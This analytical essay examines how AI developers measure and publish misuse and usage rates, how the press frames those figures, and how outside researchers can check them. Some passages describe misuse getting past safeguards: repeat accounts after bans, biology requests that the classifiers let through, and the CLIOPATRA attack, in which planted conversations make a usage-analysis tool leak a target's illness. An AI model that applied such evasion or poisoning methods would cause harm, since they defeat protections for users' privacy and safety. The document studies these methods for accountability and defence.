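In October 2026, Anthropic estimated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who were using its products "in violation of our usage policy or commercial terms". Van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, calculated that this was at least $814 million, using first-half revenue because the prospectus did not yet give third-quarter revenue. Anthropic added the missing figures a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives revenue of $33.242 billion for the nine months, which makes those customers' share about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

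These percentages are far higher than anything in the developers' usage studies, but they don't measure harm. A company that resells Claude in an unsupported country breaks the terms even if its customers only write school essays. Measuring by revenue also gives the most weight to the biggest spenders. A reseller might pay millions, while a stalker on the free plan doesn't appear in the estimate.

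The figure covers only the customers Anthropic caught. EconoTimes notes that the estimate may change as monitoring improves, and that some users return through replacement accounts.

Even so, it weakens the argument that a developer can't express misuse as a share. Anthropic faced incomplete detection, repeat offenders and uncertain definitions, and it dealt with these problems by giving a range and describing its limits. Investors needed the figure because the revenue might disappear, and a company can be liable for misleading them.

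### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published rates for a subject at least as delicate as misuse. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show possible signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column of the table applies these rates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

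| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The two suicide rates also measure different things. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

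OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign, and outside clinicians checked its definitions. It then measured how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that to catch a useful share of the real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also says the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

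But OpenAI doesn't publish how often its system is wrong, and it gives no error range. At such low rates, even rare errors matter. A system that wrongly flagged 1 harmless message in 10,000 would produce the 0.01% for psychosis and mania even if no user had either. OpenAI's clinicians presumably saw enough real cases to rule that out. But the system may also miss real cases, so readers still can't tell whether the true figure is half the published one or twice as high.

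The rates also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. As OpenAI points out, among hundreds of millions of people, many would be in crisis whether or not they used a chatbot. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* discusses the rates under a name that suggests ChatGPT might make people ill.

OpenAI discloses less about its own part in the harm. It estimates that a model update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many unsatisfactory answers. The company also publishes pass rates of 91% and higher from its tests, but it chose especially hard conversations for those tests and warns that they don't represent ordinary traffic. The public therefore has no estimate of how many people in danger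 get bad answers from ChatGPT, although OpenAI has estimated how many talk to it.

The same rate can sound trivial or alarming. OpenAI described these conversations as "extremely rare", since they involve 0.15% of users. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, a TechCrunch report, multiplied that percentage by the number of users. Both descriptions are fair. The percentage better describes what a typical user does, but a health ministry estimating how many people a crisis line might have to help needs the total.

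The multiplication can also mislead. Plenty of people talk to ChatGPT about suicide without planning it, including students writing essays and worried friends, so the headline describes a much larger group than OpenAI measured. The weekly figure also doesn't give a yearly one. The total for the year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each time.

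### Grok's images, counted from outside

Outsiders can sometimes measure a harm without the developer's help. On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and many used it to make the people pictured appear undressed or in bikinis. The Independent reports that X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January.

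Grok posted its images publicly on X, so anyone with the means could collect them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images Grok had produced over 11 days, and used an AI tool to help label the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualised. Scaling this up to the full collection gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images.

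The last few digits of that number are not meaningful. With a sample of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, so sampling alone leaves a range of roughly 2.97 to 3.03 million. False positives have little effect on the estimate because the harm was so common. If 65% of the images were sexualised, a tool with 99% sensitivity and specificity would flag 64.7% of them.

The estimate for children is much less reliable. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts it at 23,000, which implies about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. A tool that wrongly put 1% of the other images in this category would add about 200 false cases to the 100, so the figure depends on how carefully people checked the images the tool flagged.

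The definition makes a larger difference than the sampling. The New York Times (2026) estimated, conservatively by its own account, that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. The newspaper looked at nine days, not 11, and left out men and children. Both counts show that making sexualised images was a main use of the feature, but not how many of the people depicted had objected or agreed. The Center didn't examine the prompts, so a user who altered her own picture would count the same as a man who undressed a colleague.

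This method works only where the product publishes its output. It would miss any image a user made privately with Grok, and nobody could use it to count fraud on ChatGPT.

### How social media companies measure prevalence

Facebook and YouTube faced the same questions years ago, when critics complained that counts of deleted posts didn't show how much harmful material people saw. Both companies now use samples to estimate prevalence, the share of views that are of content that breaks their rules. Facebook's owner, Meta, draws a random sample of views and has reviewers label the content. It estimated that 0.10% to 0.11% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech. YouTube estimated that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules.

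Meta has also had to measure rare violations. For some kinds of content, it takes larger samples from places where violations are more likely, much as an AI developer might have people read every flagged conversation but only some of the others. For the rarest kinds, such as terrorist propaganda, it has published only an upper limit on the rate.

Prevalence is a better test of a company's enforcement than a count of removals. Facebook could delete twice as many posts because its policing improved or because people posted more hate speech. But if hate speech falls from 11 views in 10,000 to 5 under the same definition, people are seeing less of it.

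The definition sometimes changes, however. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, so a post that counted as a violation in December might not count in February. The rate could then fall even if what users saw hadn't changed. To keep the series comparable, Meta would have to apply the old rules to the new sample as well, and publish both results.

An average also doesn't show who is affected. Ten views in 10,000 could mean that everybody sees a little hate speech, or that people in a few countries or groups see a great deal. Meta samples and labels its own content, and it decides how often to publish. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is the first in a half-yearly series that replaces quarterly reports, so a sudden rise can now go unreported for longer.

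A chatbot developer could copy most of this method by sampling conversations instead of views. It would work best for harms that a reader can recognise from the conversation alone, such as malware, sexual content involving real people, or dangerous answers to someone in crisis. For fraud, the developer could report only a minimum rate.

A rate also gives every conversation the same weight, so one conversation that helped somebody make a dangerous virus would barely change a total that included a million rude jokes. Officials learn more about harms of that kind from a detailed account of the case than from any percentage.

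## What framing does to the press, the public and policymakers

Most people learn of a developer's report through a headline, a summary or a line in an official's speech rather than by reading it in full. These have room for one number but little explanation of its limits. Anthropic's economic index, which reports shares for augmentation and automation, and its threat report of September 2026 both received enough coverage to show what these short accounts leave out.

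### From the economic index to the headlines

Anthropic gave the first edition of the index to Axios as an exclusive in February 2025. The index put augmentation at 57% and automation at 43%. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) opened with the claim that "today's AI users" treat the technology more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper. But Anthropic had studied only Claude users, and only part of what they did, so anyone who stopped after the first paragraph came away with a claim about AI users in general that nobody had measured. Further down, Deep Ganguli, who led the company's societal impacts team, explained that it had filtered the sample "down to only conversations that are actually about work". Jack Clark, a co-founder, called the difference between delegating and collaborating "subtle".

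The Decoder reported more of the limits. It said that the data excluded API and enterprise customers, and that some apparent automation might be augmentation. For example, if someone takes a finished draft from Claude and rewrites it outside the chat, the log doesn't record her edits. But The Decoder added its own judgement with the word "only" in one caption, which read "Only 43% of applications focus on full automation".

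Anthropic's first figures for the API, released in September 2025, showed that 77% of business uses there followed an automation pattern, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. A reporter could accurately have written that week that usage was about evenly split between automation and other patterns when people typed to Claude themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) led with the API figure instead, and correctly described it as a share of companies' usage.

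Other outlets reported Anthropic's figure for the share of usage that was automated as a share of businesses. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers*, wrote that "most businesses (77%)" were using Claude to automate work. Landymore, in *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI’s Effects on Job Market*, also gave the figure as 77% of businesses. The share of usage that is automated doesn't determine the share of businesses that automate. If one large company sends 770 automated requests and nine small ones send 230 collaborative requests between them, 77% of usage is automated, but only 10% of the businesses automate anything. If all ten companies automate 77% of their requests, the usage figure is the same, but the share of businesses is 100%.

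A day later, *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z’s worst fears about AI* (Rogelberg, 2025) presented the finding as a story about young people's jobs. Its headline also called business automation "a massive threat to entry-level jobs", though its first sentence said more cautiously that the data "may stoke" those fears. The data could not confirm a fear about entry-level jobs, because an API record doesn't show whether a person used to do the task or how old that person was.

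In January 2026 augmentation was again ahead of automation on Claude.ai, by 52% to 45%, and the coverage became calmer. PYMNTS based its headline, *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, on that split. In its own summary, Anthropic stated right after the Claude.ai result that automation remained dominant in the API. PYMNTS mentioned this near the end, without a number. Anthropic had not measured oversight either. Someone who asks Claude to explain a tax rule counts towards augmentation without overseeing any work.

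The API figures could have supported the opposite headline. Imagine pooling the two sources, with a fraction *w* of the pool coming from the API. With the figures from autumn 2025, the automated share would be

49% + *w* × (77% − 49%),

which passes 50% once the API makes up about 4% of the pool. For January, if the API share was still 77%, the API would have to make up about 16%. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the sources apart, because an API record isn't equivalent to a conversation. But as long as there are two figures, each outlet can choose the one that suits its story.

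### From the index to official documents

Officials who cite Anthropic's research don't necessarily cite the shares. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, mentioned the first index paper in a footnote to his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). He listed it among studies that compare job descriptions with assumptions about what AI could feasibly do. Handa and colleagues actually counted what people asked Claude to do. The slip is small, but a reader of the footnote would mistake a study of one company's customers for an estimate of what the technology can do.

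In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, used Anthropic's 2026 study of jobs, by Massenkoff and McCrory. Lane repeated the study's finding on unemployment and its more tentative finding on the hiring of young workers. The speech's main text names the two economists but not their employer, Anthropic.

When the American president's economic advisers discussed jobs in the White House report *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they used payroll data and studies of exposed occupations, not the augmentation and automation shares. They called the picture mixed.

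In October 2025, three weeks after the headlines about 77%, the minority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP) published a much more alarming estimate in *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025). They reported that nearly 100 million American jobs could be lost within ten years, including those of 89% of fast-food and counter workers and 47% of truck drivers. To produce these figures, they had asked ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. They also quoted Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office work. A chatbot's prediction and a chief executive's forecast are both weaker evidence than a count of real conversations, even an incomplete one.

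The fullest retelling of the shares was in a policy essay, Anton Leicht's "The Augmentation-Automation Race" in American Affairs. According to MINT Lab's summary, Leicht gives the split of 52% to 45% and also notes that automation dominates the API. He uses both facts to argue that the outcome is still open and that policy can influence it. He wants lower taxes on employing people relative to AI equipment, and a law requiring developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies.

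Developers also suggest to policymakers how to interpret the numbers. When it launched Signals in February 2026, OpenAI wrote that if usage patterns "suggest augmentation rather than replacement in many settings", the focus shifts towards productivity, mobility and the quality of work. Signals can't test that condition. It can record that a user asked for a summary of a contract, but not whether the user's firm then hired fewer paralegals. The first release also covered only consumer accounts, and an employer replacing staff would be more likely to use a business product.

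### How the biological cases led the coverage

Biology takes up roughly an eighth of the text of Anthropic's September 2026 report, but several headlines put it first. The Florida radio station WDBO ran the Associated Press story as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, a headline that continued "that could have supported biological weapons". Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* also put biology first. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* did not, and its opening list of harms ended with biological research, so outlets could cover the report without leading with biology.

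Some coverage dropped the most important qualification. Anthropic wrote that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it did not assert that the scientists meant harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The difference is large because the work in all five cases could also have served medicine, and one researcher's stated aim was to develop new painkillers.

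The Associated Press kept the warning that the cases "aren't typical misuse", but it also wrote that Anthropic had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified, which doesn't fit the details Anthropic gives.

| Biological case | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application on the chikungunya virus | The classifier blocked the requests. The operator of the platform returned within days of a ban, and Claude later helped to edit the group's research papers |
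| Bird flu in mammals | The classifier kept the researcher on weaker models, which helped with planning and data analysis |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Nothing blocked the request, and Claude drafted a whole grant application |
| Venoms | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Redesigned toxins | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

Anthropic says the last two results were by design, because its classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Both the Associated Press and Combs chose the chikungunya application as their biological example, and neither described the other four cases. Their readers therefore learned that the classifier had stopped the first request in that case, but not that it had let the work through in three others.

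Neither article mentioned that Anthropic had searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, the closest the biology section comes to a total. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. Anthropic also concluded that its cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. It put the search results and this conclusion at the end of the section, where a reporter on a deadline was least likely to reach them.

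Anthropic's presentation of the section on biology helped put it at the top of news coverage, because editors look for stories that are serious and new. The company called biological misuse one of the most serious risks of advanced AI and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

### Framing choices that change the impression

One of the simplest framing choices is whether to report a share or a count. TechCrunch's headline presented OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users as more than a million people, and any small share of a large service can be made to look large in the same way. *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* (Zao-Sanders, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's users were sending about 20 billion messages a week in late 2025, so a subject with 1.9% of messages had about 380 million a week.

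Readers also need to know which group a percentage describes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made this clear when it summarized Anthropic's study of cyber misuse for clients. Its *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic had banned all the accounts in the study, then says that 67.3% "of the 832 accounts" had used AI to write malware. This wording keeps readers from mistaking the figure for a share of all Claude users.

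Developers also choose whether to count conversations, accounts or people. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese studio running dating apps on which Claude played most of the people users could meet. One could describe this as a single case, more than 20 apps, over 4,700 invented personalities, at least 25,000 people drawn into conversation, or 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A police force would want the number of people, while a company estimating the load on its classifiers would want the number of messages. Anthropic gives all five numbers, so a journalist could accurately report any of them.

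Reports can also describe either what people attempted or the harm they did. Anthropic's introduction refers to people who "tried to use Claude for malicious activity", which suggests failure. But the Russian espionage group in the report scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, and its wider campaign took mail from at least eight organisations. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency. In other cases, "tried" is the right word. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic reports only the claim.

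"Disrupted" raises a similar problem, because it describes what the company did and leaves out what the user had already achieved. Anthropic's section on conventional weapons defines the word as banning every account the company could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". Yet the rocket builders in Yemen had already made an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude. In another case, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a campaign by Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second. Anthropic may well have made these operations slower and more expensive, but readers would not learn from a headline that used "disrupted" what had happened before the ban.

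The last choice is whether to count only work or all use. Ganguli explained that Anthropic's 57% for augmentation was a share of work conversations, not of everything people did with Claude. The choice of what to count also affects comparisons between companies. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT dominates personal uses, while Anthropic’s Claude has the edge*, compared two studies that appeared on the same day and noted that OpenAI's covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI had left out its business plans and its API, while Anthropic had just added API traffic. Claude attracts more programmers, so the contrast in the headline was probably real, but the difference in what the studies included made it look larger.

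### Companionship: first place, or 2% of messages

The choice of unit and sample also explains a dispute about how many people turn to chatbots for comfort. Zao-Sanders, who runs a consultancy, ranked AI uses in a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, based on posts about AI in public forums such as Reddit. Therapy and companionship came first. Later that year OpenAI reported that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and noted the discrepancy in its paper.

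Companionship ranked first in Zao-Sanders' data with only about 4% of the posts. That was enough because Zao-Sanders divided the posts among more than 100 uses. At least 20 of the top 100 concerned writing, and if each had only 0.5% of the posts, a single writing category would have had 10% and ranked first. OpenAI uses about two dozen topics, and its three largest broad groups cover 78% of messages. With categories that wide, companionship could not come near the top.

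The samples also differ. People write on forums about what moved them. A man whom a chatbot helped through his divorce may describe it to strangers, but he is unlikely to post about the spreadsheet formula it fixed. Zao-Sanders regards this as a strength of the method, because posts show uses that matter greatly to a few people. He points out that reports of psychosis linked to AI appeared a few months after his ranking. OpenAI's sample gives a message about the divorce the same weight as one about the formula, and it leaves out people who opted out of training.

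Neither source shows how many people use chatbots this way. If each of them sent ten such messages a week, the 380 million messages would come from 38 million people, nearly 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. If each sent 100, the messages would come from 3.8 million people, or about 0.5%. A regulator worried about dependence would be more concerned by the second case, although it involves fewer people.

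Zao-Sanders, defending his own study, considers the gap between 4% and 1.9% small and attributes it to method. One figure is about twice the other, but a share of posts and a share of messages measure different things, so they could have differed much more without either being wrong. The figures for coding are further apart, at 36% in Anthropic's sample, 8% in Zao-Sanders' and 4.2% in OpenAI's.

### What experiments can add

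The headlines show what readers were exposed to but not how it affected them, and surveys alone can't settle that. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023 to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, accounting for how often people came across AI and news about it. Such a survey can show that people who see more risk also want more regulation, but not that a frightening article caused either view, since people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

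Learning more about AI doesn't necessarily change what people want done about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which was also observational, found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information were more aware of the European Union's rules, but that this did not translate directly into support for regulation. Support depended more on whether people thought the existing rules were adequate.

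An experiment that assigns wording at random can show whether the wording, rather than habit, causes people's responses. In 2000 the psychologists Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published an experiment that tested something close to the choice between a share and a count. They asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess the risk of violence professionally, whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of those told that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those told that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one.

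In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. A headline can therefore raise concern about its subject, at least briefly, without reducing other concerns.

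Neither experiment used a developer's usage study or threat report, and the headlines in the second differed in content as well as presentation. Researchers could cheaply run a direct test by showing one group that 77% of API use is automated, a second that 52% of Claude.ai conversations are augmentation, and a third both figures with their limits, then asking everyone about regulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% support, they would need about 1,600 people in each group.

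### Whether readers correct for the source

Framing may matter less than critics fear if readers keep in mind who wrote the reports, as some clearly do. Zao-Sanders advises business leaders to remember that companies often publish research because it serves their interests, and Combs mentions accusations that AI companies generate panic to show how powerful their models are. If most readers reason like this, flattering reports persuade them less than developers hope.

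The record also partly supports OpenAI's argument that anecdotes would drive the debate if developers published nothing. Anyone who had concluded from a ranking that most people talk to ChatGPT about their feelings could correct that impression with the 1.9% figure. The Senate staff's estimate of 100 million jobs shows the kind of figure that can enter the debate when officials lack good data. Anthropic's economists had usage data to work with, which is partly why Lane could tell central bankers that highly exposed workers had not seen a systematic rise in unemployment.

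But distrusting the developer doesn't make up for the missing detail. A sceptic who reads that 77% of businesses automate work with Claude may suspect exaggeration and lower the figure, but the true share could just as well be higher. Anthropic didn't make the mistake, so doubting the company doesn't help to correct it. Readers also can't discount a finding for its source unless they know the source, and someone who heard only the main text of Lane's speech would not have known that the two economists worked for an AI developer.

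## Whether outsiders can check without exposing users or helping attackers

Readers who distrust a developer's figures can't correct them without access to the underlying conversations. Developers have good reasons to refuse that access, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and because a detailed account of misuse can teach others to copy it. Since late 2025, Anthropic, a group of privacy researchers and an American court have each tested how much these reasons justify withholding.

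### The problem as it stood in 2024

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil rights organisation, described a "use case information gap". Researchers could test whether a chatbot would give bad advice about elections, but could not find out how many people asked it for election advice. After one such test, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Without usage figures, nobody could judge whether the benefit of preventing misinformation outweighed the loss of useful answers to voters.

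When Nicholas compared five chatbots, no major AI company had publicly shared chat records with outside researchers, and only ChatGPT let users download their own conversations. Nicholas proposed that users donate conversations, that companies publish statistics on sensitive fields such as health, and that companies either open their records to researchers or run queries for them. Usage studies now supply some of these statistics, donated conversations have made projects such as the AI Observatory possible, and company-run queries came later.

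Nicholas also saw that outsiders could not always tell a user's intent, even from complete records. A request for an email demanding payment might come from a fraudster or from someone too embarrassed to ask a colleague for money. Raw conversations are also valuable to competitors, who could use them to train their own models. Researchers at Berkeley spent $300 training a model on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations and reported that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as scored by GPT-4.

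Companies have also used privacy as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook shut down a New York University project whose volunteers used a browser extension to share the political adverts they saw. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the regulator replied that the project didn't breach the settlement and called the argument "a pretext". Unlike those volunteers, however, most of the people in a chatbot company's records haven't agreed to share their data with researchers.

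### Anthropic's pilot with three research groups

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups research their own questions using its usage data: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic ran the questions through Anthropic Insights, which groups conversations without showing them to anyone. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The Stanford and Oxford labs studied Claude.ai, and METR studied the coding tool Claude Code.

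Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the samples came from the Free, Pro and Max plans and left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample was further limited to people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The researchers received the names, descriptions and sizes of groups, along with simple tallies, but no conversations.

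The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds:

- users' privacy;
- information that could help people break its usage policies;
- its own confidential information;
- the accuracy of the research.

Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company asked them to correct parts of their description of its tool. It also released the data it had given them, so anyone can test whether their conclusions follow from the tables.

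Stanford found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Legal and financial questions were prominent among them. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it. Misunderstandings were common, but they often led people to say more clearly what they wanted.

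In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and a user's cheerfulness may just as easily have made Claude warmer. The researchers also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment went together much as they do when people browse the web.

METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results rest on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, which correlated with times METR had from an earlier study of developers. Neither METR nor Oxford had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the results in August.

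Stanford's first result is slightly awkward for Anthropic because it shows people relying on Claude where mistakes can have serious consequences, while METR's is good publicity. None of the three groups set out to measure how common fraud or dangerous advice is, so the pilot shows that outsiders can ask their own questions but provides no new estimates of these rates, which are the most disputed.

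### What Anthropic removed for security

Anthropic shared most of the descriptions of conversation groups that involved misuse, but withheld those that showed how users had got around its safeguards, rather than just what they had attempted. It told the researchers which groups it had changed or removed, and why.

| Partner | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
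| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages don't measure how many people evaded the safeguards, because a group's description tends to reflect its most worrying conversations, and the rest may be ordinary.

Redactions of this size can't change a large result much. Suppose Stanford had found that users set the direction in 74% of the conversations left after the removals. Even if the missing 4.28% had been left out of the study entirely, the figure for the whole sample would lie between 71% and 75%. The effect on a rare use could be proportionally much larger, because a use with a published share of 1% could have a true share as high as 5% if every missing conversation belonged to it.

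Anthropic's distinction is sensible. A fraudster could learn a good deal from a description of a request that worked, but nothing useful from the number of other fraudsters. Based on the pilot, security justifies withholding a small part of the results, but not a rate of misuse.

Oxford also lost all the results for one question, which the 3.33% doesn't include. Anthropic strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. It may well have been right, but Oxford's researchers couldn't check because they couldn't read the conversations. Accuracy is the easiest of the four grounds for review to apply too broadly.

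### The privacy audit

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave it to specialists at the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available, to try to identify users or cause any of the other harms on a list Anthropic had written. The list covers linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, learning a secret about them, exposing a small group, and exposing an organisation's confidential plans. The imagined attacker is a competent outsider with access to the best AI models and any public source.

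The specialists identified nobody and found no violation. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project, because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the software. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group, which will also hide more of the rare uses.

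Even a table without names can reveal information about one person. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration, 29% show medium, and the figure for high frustration is hidden because the category is too small. Anyone can still work out that one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person.

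Anthropic states that an unflattering discovery about how people use Claude is a research result, not a privacy harm. If the company keeps to that, it can't cite privacy to suppress an embarrassing finding.

### The dispute over planted conversations

Outside researchers had already attacked a local copy of the tool. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built the copy from Anthropic's published description and filled it with real public chats and invented medical ones. By planting conversations of their own, they got the tool to reveal a target's illness in up to 65% of cases, and the illnesses they named were almost always correct. The attacker needed to know only the target's age, sex and one symptom. Claude's final check for private details missed major leaks.

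Anthropic considers such planting possible but thinks the effort would far outweigh the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so the attacker wouldn't know when to act, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected and then pass human review. The target's conversation would have to be in the sample too. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a thousand, the target's would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of inclusion, however many conversations the attacker planted. The experiment removed this obstacle by always including the target's conversation.

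Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know a study's design in advance, and Anthropic has described malicious customers who send it millions of messages. When Annamalai's team told Anthropic about the weakness, the company acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to the tool.

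Tighter access would be a poor solution if it kept outside researchers away. The attack works on published descriptions of groups, including those from the company's own studies, so the danger would remain even if only employees could choose the questions. A mathematical guarantee would address it more directly. Kairouz works at Google, which has developed such guarantees and competes with Anthropic, but the experiment should be judged by its results.

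Google has published methods with stronger privacy guarantees. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a way to summarize chatbot use with differential privacy at every step. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) goes further for Recorder, the transcription app on Google's phones. The phone encrypts a transcript, and only approved software on secure hardware can decrypt it. A language model on that hardware sorts the transcript into a category, such as a meeting or a reminder, and the system adds noise to the totals before Google receives them.

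Google publishes the software, so outside experts can confirm that Google's staff never see a transcript, as the company promises users. They can't confirm that the model sorted the transcripts correctly, so they can't verify Google's findings about its users. They also can't ask their own questions.

### What the researchers couldn't check

Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted. It helped them make their questions workable, ran and paid for the analyses, and had the final say over which results to share. It had practical reasons for this, as the partnerships began in February and Anthropic describes the work as slow and expensive even with groups it knew. But a company confident in its results could invite a critic to be its next partner.

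A more serious limit is that nobody could read the conversations to see whether Claude had labelled them correctly. Anthropic's own researchers can't read them either, but they revise their questions over several weeks, checking the results each time. The outside groups had to practise on WildChat, whose users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

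Checking was easier in METR's earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), because METR could read the transcripts. To check that its software was separating messages typed by people from messages written by AI, METR looked at 100 random messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. This suggests an error rate below about 3% for that user.

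The same check in the pilot would have exposed very few people. If readers had read 400 of the 250,000 conversations, fewer than one in 600, and found 40 with the wrong label, they could have estimated the error rate for that question at about 7% to 13%.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers subjects close to METR's, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. If METR reaches similar conclusions with its own questions, those conclusions will depend less on one team's wording. But both studies use Claude as the judge, so their agreement wouldn't rule out a mistake that Claude makes every time.

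### Why a forced question overstates harm

Anthropic warns about one such mistake in the appendix. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation without allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", Claude will find something wrong in all of them.

Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude for a lasagne recipe and ten get bad advice. If a study has Claude name the fault in every conversation, Claude might list too many steps in one recipe and a missing allergy warning in another, and the study would find problems in 100% of conversations. If Claude can also answer that there is no fault, but still wrongly flags 5% of the good answers, the study would find about 60 problems, or 6%, which is much closer to the true rate of 1% but still six times as high.

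The wording of the group descriptions adds to the exaggeration. Anthropic instructs Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly and slightly prefers descriptions that do. This helps safety staff, who would rather look into a false alarm than miss a real case. In a published table, though, ordinary legal guidance can appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging as overconfidence.

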